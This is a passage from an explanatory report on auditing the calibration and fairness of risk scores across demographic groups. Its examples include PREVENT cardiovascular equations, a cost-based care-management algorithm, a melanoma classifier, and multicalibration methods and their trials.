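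The problem is smaller for PATTERN, because most federal prisoners leave when their sentence ends, whatever their risk. But the audit doesn't cover people still in prison, and it left out 2,424 released people, mostly because they had entered prison before the current classification system began in 2006. Everyone in the sample left prison before PATTERN came into use in January 2020, so researchers calculated their scores afterwards from old records. From the next group onwards, the score can affect how early people leave prison, so a change in later arrests may be due to the timing of release as well as the accuracy of the score.

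## Audits of medical risk scores and image classifiers

Many medical scores are probabilities, unlike COMPAS and PATTERN scores, so an auditor can compare them directly with the outcomes in each group. Scores for cardiovascular disease are a good first example because American guidelines tie treatment to a stated level of risk.

### From the Pooled Cohort Equations to PREVENT

From 2013, American doctors used the Pooled Cohort Equations to estimate a patient's ten-year risk of atherosclerotic cardiovascular disease (heart attacks, strokes and coronary deaths caused by fatty deposits in the arteries). The equations differed by sex and race. According to *Race and Ethnicity in Cardiovascular Disease Risk Prediction for Multiethnic Populations*, the developers used data on 20,338 white and 4,288 African American people. Patients of any other race got the equations for white people, which overestimated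 risk for Asian and Hispanic patients. Yan, Bacong and colleagues (2025) found in *Performance of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations* that the Pooled Cohort Equations overestimated risk in every racial and ethnic group studied.

The American Heart Association introduced a replacement, PREVENT, in 2023. It has separate equations for men and women but does not use race. *Bridging the Gap in Racial/Ethnic Disparities* reports that the developers had data on 3.2 million adults, of whom 13% were Black, 5% Hispanic and 3% Asian. The base version uses age, cholesterol, blood pressure, kidney function, diabetes, smoking and medication. The full version can add a measure of long-term blood sugar, a urine test and an index of neighbourhood deprivation. Both versions also predict heart failure and "total" cardiovascular disease, which combines heart failure with atherosclerotic disease.

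Doctors' decisions now depend on these figures. The commentary *The 2026 ACC/AHA Dyslipidemia Guideline* describes how the American cholesterol guideline replaced the old equations with PREVENT and set new categories: low risk below 3%, borderline from 3%, intermediate from 5% and high from 10%. In *The coverage gap in PREVENT*, Harris, Bilker and colleagues (2026) report that another guideline uses a total risk of 7.5% as the threshold for two types of drug in many patients with type 2 diabetes.

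The American College of Cardiology's *How Well Does the PREVENT Model Predict 10-Year ASCVD Risk* (2025) summarises a test of the PREVENT risk score on 270,320 patients in four health systems. Calibration varied widely by system, sex and race, so a group's ratio of observed to expected cases in one system may not hold in another.

### Asian and Pacific Islander adults

American health statistics often count Asian people together with Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders. Au, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separated them in *PREVENT Equation Performance in Asian and Native Hawaiian and Other Pacific Islander Groups*, using the records of 542,848 members of Kaiser Permanente Southern California, a large health system. During up to ten years of follow-up from 2009, 31,556 members developed cardiovascular disease.

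The table shows the observed-to-expected ratio for total cardiovascular disease, with 95% intervals. Au and colleagues divide predicted by observed risk, so the table inverts their figures. A ratio above 1 means the predictions were too low.

| Group | People | Base equations | Full equations |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 424,277 | 1.19 (1.18–1.20) | 1.59 (1.56–1.61) |
| Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander | 7,716 | 1.16 (1.05–1.32) | 1.35 (1.22–1.52) |
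| Asian, all | 110,855 | 0.85 (0.83–0.88) | 1.04 (1.02–1.08) |
| Filipino | 35,490 | 0.94 (0.90–0.98) | 1.10 (1.04–1.14) |
| Chinese | 13,874 | 0.78 (0.71–0.84) | 1.01 (0.93–1.10) |
| South Asian | 9,793 | 0.93 (0.85–1.03) | 1.19 (1.08–1.32) |
| Vietnamese | 8,524 | 0.81 (0.72–0.93) | 1.03 (0.92–1.18) |
| Korean | 5,843 | 0.72 (0.64–0.81) | 0.93 (0.83–1.04) |
| Japanese | 5,226 | 0.81 (0.73–0.89) | 1.02 (0.92–1.12) |
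| Other Southeast Asian | 5,197 | 0.96 (0.84–1.10) | 1.20 (1.05–1.39) |

The base equations overestimated risk for Asian adults and underestimated it for Pacific Islanders. An audit that combined the two groups would have missed the second error. Asian adults accounted for 4,135 cases and Pacific Islanders for 416, so the combined ratio of observed to predicted risk would be about 0.87, close to the figure for Asian adults alone.

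Measures of discrimination did not reveal this. The concordance index was 0.76 for white adults, 0.77 for Asian adults and 0.76 for Pacific Islanders.

The differences are large enough to affect treatment. If a group's ratio were the same at every score, a total risk of 7.5% from the base equations would mean a real risk of 8.9% for a white adult and 5.4% for a Korean adult. For atherosclerotic disease alone, the ratio for Chinese adults was 0.67. Under the same assumption, a Chinese adult with a score of 5%, the start of the intermediate category, would have a real risk of 3.4%, which is in the borderline category.

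Au and colleagues suggest that the additional facts in the full equations may improve predictions for Asian adults, whose ratio of observed to predicted disease moved from 0.85 to 1.04. But the full equations lowered predictions in every group, by between 14% and 25%. This helped the groups whose risk the base equations had overestimated most, such as Korean and Chinese adults. But it turned slight overestimates for Filipino, South Asian and other Southeast Asian adults into larger underestimates, and it worsened the underestimates for white adults and Pacific Islanders. White adults had 59% more disease than the full equations predicted, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of the miscalibration as modest. The white ratio also rose from 1.40 times the Asian ratio with the base equations to 1.52 times with the full ones.

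Some of the error may come from the records. About 30% of the members had no recorded smoking status, and Au and colleagues counted them as non-smokers, which lowers the predictions for those who did smoke. Blood sugar test results were missing for 76% of white and 70% of Asian adults, and urine test results were missing even more often. The equations have a term for missing results, but it may not suit patients whose doctors had no reason to order those tests.

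### Removing race and putting it back

Adding race to a model can correct its estimate of a group's average risk. In *Omitting Race, Ethnicity from Risk Models May Lead to Health Disparities*, Kennedy reports on a 2023 study by Khor, Haupt and colleagues, who predicted the recurrence of colorectal cancer in 4,230 patients from the same Californian health system. A model without race or ethnicity was less well calibrated for minority patients than for white patients, and it missed a larger share of recurrences among minority patients. Adding race and ethnicity improved the calibration slope and reduced the false negative rates.

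As with women's COMPAS scores, the reason is probably that a model fits the larger of two groups better when it doesn't distinguish between them. Khor and colleagues also tried fitting a separate model for each group, but this did not improve fairness further, possibly because some groups were too small. Small groups are a general problem for separate models, since each model can learn only from its own group's cases.

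How much race improves calibration also depends on how broad the racial categories are. Suppose PREVENT's developers multiplied every Asian adult's base prediction by 0.85, which would make the predictions correct on average for Asian adults as a whole. The ratio of observed to predicted risk for Korean adults would rise from 0.72 to 0.85, which is closer to 1. But the ratio for Filipino adults would rise from 0.94 to 1.11, turning a slight overestimate into a larger underestimate. This could move some Filipino adults below a treatment threshold, even though they had the highest rate of cardiovascular disease of the Asian groups after adjustment for age and sex. A separate correction for each ethnic group would avoid this, but almost a quarter of the Asian adults had not stated an ethnicity.

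### Patients without blood tests

Au and colleagues excluded everyone without the cholesterol, blood pressure or kidney results that PREVENT requires. Yan and colleagues excluded 339,715 patients for incomplete data, almost half of those eligible. If the excluded patients have different risks, an audit of complete records may not apply to them.

*Performance of PREVENT Cardiovascular Risk in Electronic Health Record-Based Clinical Practice* (Hong, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested the PREVENT risk score at Duke University's health system in North Carolina, with and without patients who had missing results. One set contained 127,151 patients with complete records. The other contained 406,230 patients, and the researchers replaced any missing result with the median for patients of the same race and sex. The outcome was cardiovascular disease within five years.

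Discrimination was almost the same in both sets, with a concordance index of 0.77 for men and women with complete records, and 0.75 for men and 0.77 for women in the larger set. Calibration was worse in the larger set, where PREVENT underestimated risk by more. One likely reason is that a median cannot represent the patients with unusually high cholesterol or poor kidney function, who contribute much of the risk. (The replacement also lets race into a score designed to leave it out.)

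According to Harris and colleagues, calibration at Duke was worst for patients on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes, and for those from the most deprived neighbourhoods. They argue that better ways of filling in missing results won't solve this, because whether a result is missing depends on the patient's risk. For example, in American states that had not expanded Medicaid, 73% of low-income adults without insurance got the cholesterol tests they needed, compared with 94% of those with insurance. Someone who rarely sees a doctor may have both a missing test and untreated high blood pressure.

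The outcomes may be incomplete too. AJMC's *PREVENT Equations Show Strong CVD Risk Prediction in EHR Data* (2026) notes that the Duke records can miss heart attacks treated at other hospitals. If they did, PREVENT underestimated risk by more than the study shows, and the study understates the error most for the patients who most often go elsewhere. Harris and colleagues raise a similar concern about the data used to develop PREVENT. Over 90% of the sample came from a database of billing and health records, which may leave out events, particularly among disadvantaged patients. Equations fitted to such data would underestimate risk.

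Adapting PREVENT to Duke's patients improved calibration only modestly. Hong and colleagues refitted the model, trained a neural network and recalibrated the original scores, and none of these changed discrimination much. They advise health systems to check calibration in each subgroup before using PREVENT, especially where treatment depends on a risk threshold.

Large relative errors don't always affect treatment. Harris and colleagues cite a finding that PREVENT underestimated the risk of Black adults in their thirties by 46%. If such a person's real ten-year risk is 1%, the score would be about 0.54%, which is also in the low category. The same relative error would matter for someone with a real risk of 8%, who would score 4.3% and appear to be only a borderline case.

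Comparing how well a score ranks patients within each group cannot replace these checks. In *A Simplified Metric to Streamline Between-Group Fairness Assessment for Predictive Models*, Wang, Hong and colleagues applied PREVENT to 554,675 Americans, 1.8% of whom developed atherosclerotic disease. Within each race, the concordance index was between 0.77 and 0.78. They therefore propose comparing each group's members with everybody, so that the measure also reflects differences between groups in average scores and risks. But their two versions of this measure moved in opposite directions for people with public insurance: the one based on the concordance index fell from 0.68 to 0.63, while the one based on the AUC rose from 0.68 to 0.83. An observed-to-expected ratio for each group would have been easier to interpret.

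### Net benefit of statin decisions

A doctor deciding whether to prescribe a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol, needs to know the patient's risk without it. Audits usually measure risk under current care, where many patients start taking statins during the follow-up and so have fewer heart attacks. Lee, Onwuzurike and colleagues (2025), in *PREVENT and PCE Models for Estimating ASCVD Risk Stratified by Statin Exposure*, examined patients with and without statins. ConsultantLive's *Pooled Cohort Equations Outperform PREVENT in Predicting ASCVD Risk Without Statins* reports that PREVENT underestimated the risk of those who took none, and that the older Pooled Cohort Equations were closer. A score can therefore be well calibrated for patients under current care but too low for deciding whether to prescribe a statin. If one group takes statins more often than another, a comparison of the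 groups' calibration ratios will partly reflect this difference in treatment.

In *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (2022), Pfohl, Xu and colleagues used insurance records of 5.8 million Americans aged 40 to 75. They followed each patient only until the first statin prescription, so that treatment would not affect the measured outcomes. About four in five patients got a statin, died or left the database within ten years, so the analysis gave more weight to similar patients who had stayed. This weighting works only if the records explain whose follow-up ended early, so it fails if doctors gave statins to people who were at higher risk for reasons missing from the records.

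To compare models, Pfohl and colleagues put the benefits and harms of statins on one scale. From earlier trials they estimated that a moderate dose cuts a person's risk by 27.5%, whatever it was before. If p is the untreated risk, the drug therefore prevents 0.275p events per person. Suppose its harm is the same for everyone and equals h events. Treatment is worthwhile when 0.275p > h, so a decision threshold of t implies h = 0.275t, and the net benefit of treating a person is

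0.275 × (p − t).

This is the usual net benefit multiplied by 0.275 × (1 − t), so both versions rank models the same way at a given threshold. At a threshold of 7.5%, treating 1,000 people at 10% risk prevents 27.5 events and does harm equivalent to 20.6 events, a net gain of 6.9. If a miscalibrated score also leads doctors to treat 1,000 people at only 5% risk, that prevents 13.8 events and does the same harm, a net loss of 6.9.

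Pfohl and colleagues trained a standard model on all patients. They compared it with separate models for each group, models with a penalty for unequal performance, and models trained to do as well as possible in the worst-off group. The groups included combinations of race, ethnicity and sex, and patients with diabetes, kidney disease or rheumatoid arthritis. None of the alternatives consistently had a higher net benefit than the standard model at thresholds of 7.5% or 20%.

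Some of the alternative models did slightly better than the ordinary model in particular groups. To find out why, Pfohl and colleagues moved each model's threshold to the score at which the observed risk was 7.5% or 20%. After that, no alternative beat the ordinary model in any group. The alternatives that had done better did so because their probabilities were more accurate near the threshold, and recalibrating the ordinary model could produce as large a gain.

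A second experiment added a penalty for unequal error rates across race and sex. A small penalty improved calibration, because the ordinary model had overestimated risk somewhat. A large penalty equalised the error rates by pushing nearly all the scores towards the average risk. The ten-year risk ranged from 8% among Asian patients to 14% among Black patients, so with scores close to the average, most people would qualify for treatment at a threshold of 7.5% and hardly anyone would at 20%. Net benefit fell in every racial and ethnic group. Moving the thresholds to fit the observed risks recovered most of the loss, but left the error rates about as unequal as before, or more so.

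Pfohl and colleagues conclude that developers should aim for a model that is well calibrated and accurate in each group, instead of equal error rates. They restrict this advice to decisions where the records measure the outcome equally well in every group and there is no limit on how many people can get treatment.

### Health costs as a stand-in for illness

Neither condition held for a commercial score that American hospitals and insurers use to choose patients for extra care. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied it at a large teaching hospital. The hospital's programme gave patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses. Patients in the top 3% of scores qualified automatically, and doctors decided whether to enrol their other patients who scored above the 55th percentile.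 The score predicted each patient's medical costs and did not use race.

The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. The score was close to calibrated for cost within both groups, so an audit using only the financial records would have found little wrong. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, annual costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients, a difference of about 4%.

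In the hospital's medical records, however, Black patients at the 97th percentile of the score, where automatic enrolment began, had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Measurements and laboratory tests also showed that Black patients had more severe high blood pressure and diabetes than white patients with the same score. These tests matter because the number of diagnoses, like costs, depends on access to doctors.

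The score was wrong about health because the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost on average $1,801 a year less. Poorer access to care is one reason, and distrust of doctors may be another. A model that predicts costs accurately reproduces this difference, so using its predictions to measure need understates the needs of Black patients. Similarly, in the earlier example, a score calibrated to arrests differed between two groups that offended at equal rates but were arrested at unequal rates.

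Because places were limited, the error in health ranking changed which patients got in. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer selection by replacing the healthiest white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until those at the margin were equally ill. In the simulation, the share of Black patients among those automatically enrolled rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They then trained new models on the same data, changing only the outcome being predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total costs, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. Working with the company that made the score, they also tried predicting a combination of cost and health. At the same score, Black patients had more chronic conditions than white patients, and this change reduced the excess by 84%.

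Recalibrating the original score to costs in each group would not have achieved this, because the score was already nearly calibrated to costs. Pfohl and colleagues draw the same lesson and recommend checking calibration against an outcome that the records measure equally well for everyone. Such an outcome is hard to find. Laboratory results are less open to bias than spending, but many patients in the Duke records have none.

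### Skin cancer detection

The problem of small groups is worse for image classifiers, because a collection of thousands of images may contain few cases of cancer. *On the Role of Calibration in Algorithmic Fairness Benchmarking* (Dominique, Lam and colleagues, 2025) audits ADAE, the winner of a 2020 contest to recognise melanoma in photographs of skin. ADAE combines 90 sets of neural network weights. The contest's test set has 10,982 images, of which 261 (2.4%) show a melanoma. A second set, PROVE-AI, comes from a New York cancer centre. It has 603 images, 95 of them showing melanomas, and includes each patient's skin type.

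ADAE's AUC on the contest images was similar across groups. It was 0.95 for both women and men, 0.94 for patients under 50, and 0.95 for older patients. Comparisons of women and men within each age group found no significant differences.

To check calibration, Dominique and colleagues used the test by Feng and colleagues, which searches for any subgroup whose predictions are wrong. It rejected perfect calibration on both image sets, for overestimation and for underestimation. On the contest images, the test statistic was 127 for overestimation and 8 for underestimation. Apart from the prediction itself, the patient's age was the most useful variable for locating the errors, followed by sex in the test for overestimation. The AUC could not have revealed these errors because it measures only ranking.

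The test doesn't show how serious the errors are. Dominique and colleagues set the tolerance to zero, so in a large sample even a tiny error can lead to rejection. The list of useful facts doesn't show which ages had wrong scores or how wrong the scores were. About 1.3% of the images from patients under 50 showed a melanoma, compared with 3.4% of those from older patients. An observed-to-expected ratio for each age group would have shown whether the predictions reflected this difference.

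At the threshold that caught 95% of the melanomas, ADAE produced 3,157 false positives, compared with 2,294 for the model in third place. Dominique and colleagues cite ADAE's many false positives as further evidence of overestimation, but the difference shows weaker discrimination at that point of the ranking. The number of false positives at this threshold depends only on how the model ranks the images, so halving every score would halve the threshold and leave the number unchanged.

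The training data suggests a more likely cause. ADAE's developers added images from earlier contests to make up for the shortage of melanomas. As with oversampling, a model trained on a larger share of melanomas will overestimate risk where they are rarer, unless someone corrects for the difference. This would also fit the PROVE-AI results, where 16% of the images show a melanoma and the statistics for overestimation and underestimation were almost equal, at 9.3 and 9.5. PROVE-AI's much smaller sample could also explain why neither statistic was large.

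Dominique and colleagues also tested two single networks from ADAE, one of which used the patient's age and sex. For that network, age was no longer among the main sources of overestimation on the contest images, but on PROVE-AI it ranked second among the sources for both networks. One network of each kind, chosen at random, is too few to show whether giving a model the patient's age and sex improves its calibration.

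Evidence on skin colour is weaker still. Dermatologists grade skin from type I, which burns most easily, to type VI, which is the darkest. PROVE-AI has 46 images of type I, 333 of type II, 202 of type III and 22 of type IV, but none of types V and VI. The published table lists 16 melanomas for type I and 19 for type III, but the error rates in the same table imply 9 and 31.

Dominique and colleagues did not identify skin type as a source of miscalibration and conclude that ADAE was well calibrated across skin types, but the data can't support that conclusion. With 9 melanomas in 46 images, an observed-to-expected ratio of 1 would have a 95% interval of about 0.56 to 1.8. For type IV, with 3 melanomas, the interval would be about 0.35 to 2.9. As Dominique and colleagues acknowledge, the search for miscalibrated groups is also likely to favour characteristics that divide the images into large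 groups, such as sex.

The paper's discussion says that ADAE was significantly worse at ranking patients of type I than those of type II, but the paper's results contradict this. The AUC was slightly higher for type I among both men (0.89 against 0.85) and women (0.82 against 0.77), and neither difference was close to significant. The audit provides no evidence about people with the darkest skin.

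### What reporting guidance asks for

Many of these gaps are in reporting. The main reporting standard for studies of medical prediction models is TRIPOD+AI, a 27-item checklist that Collins, Moons and colleagues published in 2024. It covers both regression and machine learning models. Researchers should state which measures and plots they used to evaluate the model (the checklist's examples include calibration and clinical usefulness). They should also report the results with confidence intervals, including results for key subgroups, such as those defined by sex or ethnicity.

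Under other items, researchers who rebalanced the classes should explain why and how, and say whether they recalibrated the model afterwards. They should describe anything they did to make the model fair. They should also explain why they chose the outcome and whether it was assessed consistently across social groups, a test the cost-based score would have failed.

TRIPOD+AI is a guide to reporting, so a study can follow it and still describe a badly calibrated model. It does not set an acceptable ratio or a minimum number of cases per subgroup. PROBAST+AI, a companion tool from 2025, helps readers judge whether a study's methods probably biased its results and whether the model suits their own patients.

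Large studies still leave out subgroup calibration. Harris and colleagues note that a 2026 test of PREVENT on 6.4 million people did not report calibration by race, insurance or deprivation. They want any new cardiovascular score to include these figures, plus separate figures for patients missing at least one of the blood tests PREVENT needs.

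## Experiments with correcting scores group by group

When an audit shows that a score is too high for one group and too low for another, the obvious remedy is to recalibrate it separately for each group. With Platt scaling, the developer estimates one constant and one slope per group. The developer has to know each person's group and have enough people with the outcome in every group.

*Evaluation of Diabetes Risk Models Applied to the Prediction of Incident Dysglycaemia* (2026) recalibrated four diabetes scores this way in three cohorts: African migrants, residents of Soweto and participants in a Swedish health programme. Afterwards, the ratio of expected to observed cases and the calibration slope were close to 1 in every cohort. But a constant and a slope can't correct every error. Of the four scores, FINDRISK had the smallest remaining error among the migrants and the Swedish programme's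 participants but the largest in Soweto.

Recalibrating a score can also overcorrect it. *The ARIC predictive model reliably predicted risk of type II diabetes* (2012) tested published scores on 1,401 people in an Asian cohort, 7.8% of whom developed diabetes within 13 years. The Framingham diabetes score predicted a rate of 2.0% before recalibration and 16.9% after.

When a group has few events, nobody can tell how large its correction should be. *Same Hospital, Different Outcome* (2026) fitted one model of death after a stroke to 487 patients in northern Israel. The model predicted 25.4 deaths among Jewish patients, where 31 occurred, and 15.6 among Arab patients, where 10 occurred. Matching the predictions to the deaths would cut the average predicted risk of Arab patients by 36%. But the 95% interval for their ratio of observed to predicted deaths runs from 0.35 to 1.19, so the data are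 consistent with anything from a 65% cut to a 19% rise.

Recalibrating each group separately also fails when groups overlap. Suppose everyone in the table has a score of 0.2, and each of the four inner cells represents 1,000 people.

| Share with the outcome | Women | Men | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 30% | 10% | 20% |
| White | 10% | 30% | 20% |
| Both races | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The score is perfectly calibrated for Black people, white people, women and men, so recalibrating it by race and by sex would change nothing. Yet it predicts only two-thirds of the actual risk for Black women and twice the actual risk for Black men. In other data, correcting by sex would partly undo an earlier correction by race, because the groups overlap. The developer could fit a separate recalibration map for each combination of race and sex, but each map would need enough events within its own group.

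### Multicalibration

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, proposed a standard for overlapping groups. The developer chooses a collection of groups and a tolerance α. A score is *multicalibrated* if, in every group g of the collection,

|P(Y = 1 | S = s, g) − s| ≤ α for every score s,

apart from exceptions that cover at most a share α of the group. The collection can include any group that a simple rule can pick out from the data, such as a combination of four recorded facts.

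The motivating example for multicalibration is a lender that gives everyone in a poor community the same low probability of repaying. The score may be calibrated for the community as a whole, but it harms the members who would repay. If a rule in the collection identifies those members, multicalibration requires the lender to give them higher probabilities.

The algorithm can start from any existing score:

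1. Divide each group into narrow ranges of the score.
2. Compare the mean score with the observed frequency in every combination of group and range, leaving out combinations with too few people.
3. If a gap exceeds the tolerance, shift the scores of everyone in that combination by the size of the gap.
4. Repeat with the new scores until no gap exceeds the tolerance.

Suppose the collection for the table consists of Black people, white people, women, men and Black women. At first the only gap is for Black women, so the algorithm raises their score to 0.3. The women who still have a score of 0.2 are now all white, and 10% of them have the outcome, so the algorithm lowers their score to 0.1. The Black people who still have a score of 0.2 are all men, and the algorithm lowers their score to 0.1 too. Only white men still have a score of 0.2, and the algorithm raises it to 0.3. Adding just one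 combination, Black women, to the collection was enough to correct the scores of all four combinations of race and sex.

The procedure stops because every shift makes the score more accurate. If a combination contains a share w of the population and its gap is d, removing the gap lowers the Brier score by w × d². In the example, each of the four shifts lowers it by 0.25 × 0.1² = 0.0025, so together they lower it from 0.16 to 0.15. With a tolerance of 0.05 and a minimum share of 1%, every shift would lower it by at least 0.000025. Since the Brier score starts at 0.16 and can't fall below zero, there could be at most 6,400 shifts.

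For the same reason, multicalibration need not reduce accuracy, whereas equalising error rates often does. But the guarantee holds exactly only if the algorithm knows the true frequencies. In a sample, some gaps are due to chance, and correcting them makes the score worse for new people. The amount of data that Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove sufficient grows slowly with the number of groups, but halving the tolerance multiplies it by about 45. For a related definition that averages the error over scores, *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (Globus-Harris and Livni Navon, 2026) reports that the best possible methods need about eight times as much data to halve the error.

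### Absolute and relative tolerance

A fixed tolerance protects people poorly in groups where the outcome is rare. With α = 0.05, a group in which 40% have the outcome must get a score between 0.35 and 0.45, while a group in which 2% have it can get anything from 0 to 0.07. A score of 0.06 would be within tolerance for a group with a real risk of 1% and for another with a real risk of 11%. If doctors treat everyone who scores above 0.05, the first group gets needless treatment, and if the threshold is 0.10, the second group misses treatment it should have had.

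In 2023 La Cava and colleagues proposed *proportional multicalibration*, which divides the gap by the observed frequency:

|P(Y = 1 | S = s, g) − s| / P(Y = 1 | S = s, g) ≤ α.

With α = 0.1, a score of 0.06 is acceptable only for groups whose real risk is between 5.5% and 6.7%. When a score is acceptable for two groups, their real risks at that score differ by a factor of at most 1.1/0.9, or about 1.22.

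This protection requires many more events. The relative standard error of an observed frequency is about 10% when there are 100 events. At a risk of 1%, the developer would therefore need 10,000 people in a combination of group and score range just to make the chance error as small as the tolerance. The relative error is undefined in a combination without events, so the developer also has to set a minimum rate.

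### Trials on medical scores

The largest medical trial, reported in *Addressing bias in prediction models by improving subpopulation calibration* (2021), used the records of Clalit, an Israeli health organisation. Barda, Yona and colleagues applied an adapted version of the algorithm to the Pooled Cohort Equations for 1,021,041 patients and to FRAX, which predicts fractures caused by osteoporosis, for 1,116,324. They formed subgroups from combinations of age, sex, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and immigration history.

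Both scores were well calibrated overall but not in many of the subgroups. In preliminary results from 2019 for the Pooled Cohort Equations, the ratio comparing predicted with observed risk was above 1.49 in a fifth of the subgroups and below 0.81 in another fifth. After the correction, those limits were 1.07 and 0.97. In the published study, the correction reduced the variance of the ratio across subgroups by 98.8% for the Pooled Cohort Equations and 94.3% for FRAX.

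According to *Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle*, a 2026 review, Barda and colleagues fitted the correction to 70% of the patients and tested it on the rest, so the improvement doesn't come only from fitting chance gaps in the data. But every subgroup had at least 5,000 members. At a risk of 2%, a subgroup of 5,000 would have about 100 events, far more than most audits have for a small minority. The test patients also came from the same organisation as the patients used to fit the correction.

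Kapash, Barda and colleagues (2025) later partly addressed the second limitation in *Multiaccuracy for Subpopulation Calibration Over Distribution Shift in Medical Prediction Models*. They used a weaker standard, *multiaccuracy*, which requires only that the average score be right in each group. They tested corrected models on populations that differed from the original in place and time, or because of migration. The average error of the subgroup means was still 71.8% lower than without the correction.

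The method can work without individual outcomes. *Developing a COVID-19 mortality risk prediction model* (2020) describes a model built early in the pandemic, when its developers had only published death rates. They used the multicalibration algorithm to match its predictions to the reported rates by age and sex, so any errors in those rates would carry over into the predictions. They had planned to do the same for people with other illnesses but dropped the idea because they doubted the quality of the Chinese figures.

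Lett, Shahbandegan and colleagues (2025), in *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions*, tested whether correcting by race and gender separately is enough. Their models predicted which emergency patients would be admitted to hospital, using data from 160,016 visits to Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston and 22,222 visits to Boston Children's Hospital. They randomly split the data in half 100 times, training on one half and testing on the other. The table shows the average ECE in groups defined by race, ethnicity and gender together.

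| Correction | Beth Israel Deaconess | Boston Children's |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.083 | 0.111 |
| Each attribute separately | 0.074 | 0.086 |
| Combinations of attributes | 0.065 | 0.080 |

Correcting the combinations worked best, and the AUC stayed within 0.01 of its original value. The remaining errors are large compared with the tolerance of 0.01 that Lett and colleagues set, but some of the groups are tiny. American Indian and Alaska Native patients made 427 of the visits to Beth Israel Deaconess, so a test half had about 107 visits for each gender. In a group that small, even a perfectly calibrated score would show an ECE of several percentage points by chance. The differences between the rows are therefore better evidence than the errors themselves.

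### Ordinary training as the baseline

These trials compare a corrected score with an uncorrected one. Developers could instead use the data they would set aside for the correction to train a better model. Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, compared these two uses of the data on five data sets of ordinary records, two of text and two of images, each with 10 to 20 overlapping groups. They ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times with different settings and measured the calibration error of the worst group, using a smoothed version of ECE.

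On the ordinary records, if a model was well calibrated overall, usually no correction made it much better calibrated in the worst group. The table gives the worst group's error in a survey of American medical spending and visits. The last column is for the algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues.

| Model | Ordinary training | Isotonic regression | Multicalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.086 | 0.089 | 0.104 |
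| Random forest | 0.083 | 0.084 | 0.104 |
| Logistic regression | 0.083 | 0.097 | 0.104 |
| Decision tree | 0.166 | 0.186 | 0.104 |
| Support vector machine | 0.186 | 0.218 | 0.104 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.287 | 0.122 | 0.104 |

Hansen and colleagues conclude that multicalibration helps models that are badly calibrated to begin with, such as the last three. But the last column is the same for every model, and so is the accuracy of the corrected scores, 83.5%. This is probably because the best setting used all the data for the correction and none to train the model, so the scores came entirely from the correction algorithm. These scores are hardly informative, since only 16.9% of the people in this survey are positive and labelling everyone negative would be 83.1% accurate.

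The comparison may also miss real improvements. The survey covers about 11,000 people, and even for a perfect score, the largest error among a dozen or so small groups will be several percentage points by chance. Hansen and colleagues repeated each experiment with five divisions of the training data but always used the same test set, so their margins of error don't account for chance differences in which people ended up in the test set.

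On mortgage applications, where ordinary training left larger errors, multicalibration lowered the worst group's error by 0.03 to 0.07. For a neural network, the setting with the lowest group error reduced accuracy by about two percentage points because it set aside 40% of the training data.

Multicalibration worked better on images and text, where it lowered the worst group's error in five of six cases. For a network that detects cancer in tissue images, the error fell from 0.07 to 0.02. For a network that rates product reviews, it was 0.047 after multicalibration and 0.078 after isotonic regression. Isotonic regression did better for a network that detects abusive comments, with an error of 0.032 against 0.043. It uses no information about groups, but a single correction is enough if a score is wrong in much the same way for everyone.

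*Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) gives a theoretical reason why correcting scores after ordinary training can bring little improvement. Every multicalibration step lowers the squared error. If a network is large enough to represent these corrections, and training has found the lowest possible error, no corrections remain. Real training doesn't reach that minimum, and a small group contributes so little to the total error that training may leave its scores miscalibrated.

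### Industrial use at Meta

Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) at Meta came to a different conclusion about the value of multicalibration. *MCGrad* describes their method, which doesn't need a list of groups. It fits many small decision trees to the errors of a score and gives them the score as an additional input. A tree can then pick out, say, women over 60 with scores between 0.2 and 0.3, even if nobody named that group in advance. The corrected score becomes an input to the next round of fitting. The method stops when the log loss on separate data no longer improves, and if the first round doesn't help, it leaves the original score unchanged.

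On 11 public data sets, MCGrad reduced the multicalibration error of a logistic regression by 56% on average over a very large number of groups. Isotonic regression reduced it by 10% and the original algorithm by 1%. These results partly agree with those of Hansen and colleagues, although Tax and colleagues consider them contradictory. On the medical survey and a data set about credit card debt, which both studies used, MCGrad reduced the error by only 3% and 4%. The large gains came from census data with up to 3.2 million people, which allow a method to find small errors in many groups.

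Some of MCGrad's gain in calibration may come from using a more flexible model than the baseline. MCGrad adds hundreds of trees to a logistic regression, and it also improved the log loss by 10%. A comparison with a set of trees trained directly on the same data would have shown how much of the gain came from the better model.

Meta's systems provide a harder test, because 27 of the models there already used boosted trees with Platt scaling. In live trials, the version with MCGrad did significantly better on 24 of them. In a separate comparison of 120 models, ECE fell for 86% and log loss for 89%. In a second round with 65 models, ECE again fell for 86%, but for the worst tenth it rose by at least 26%. The researchers checked a sample of the bad results and mostly found mistakes in the data, such as training and test sets from different populations. These production results are for all users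 together, so they don't show whether calibration improved for any race, sex or age group.

Tax and colleagues had little theory to explain why the method works. Globus-Harris and Livni Navon prove that repeated rounds lead to multicalibration if the learner can make a separate adjustment for each group within each score range, and if the developer rounds the final scores to a limited set of values. The rounding is necessary because a score that takes a slightly different value for every person can have a large calibration error even if its errors don't show up in any broader range. The method doesn't necessarily need less data than earlier ones, since a learner flexible enough to make these adjustments can also overfit.

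### Language models as risk scorers

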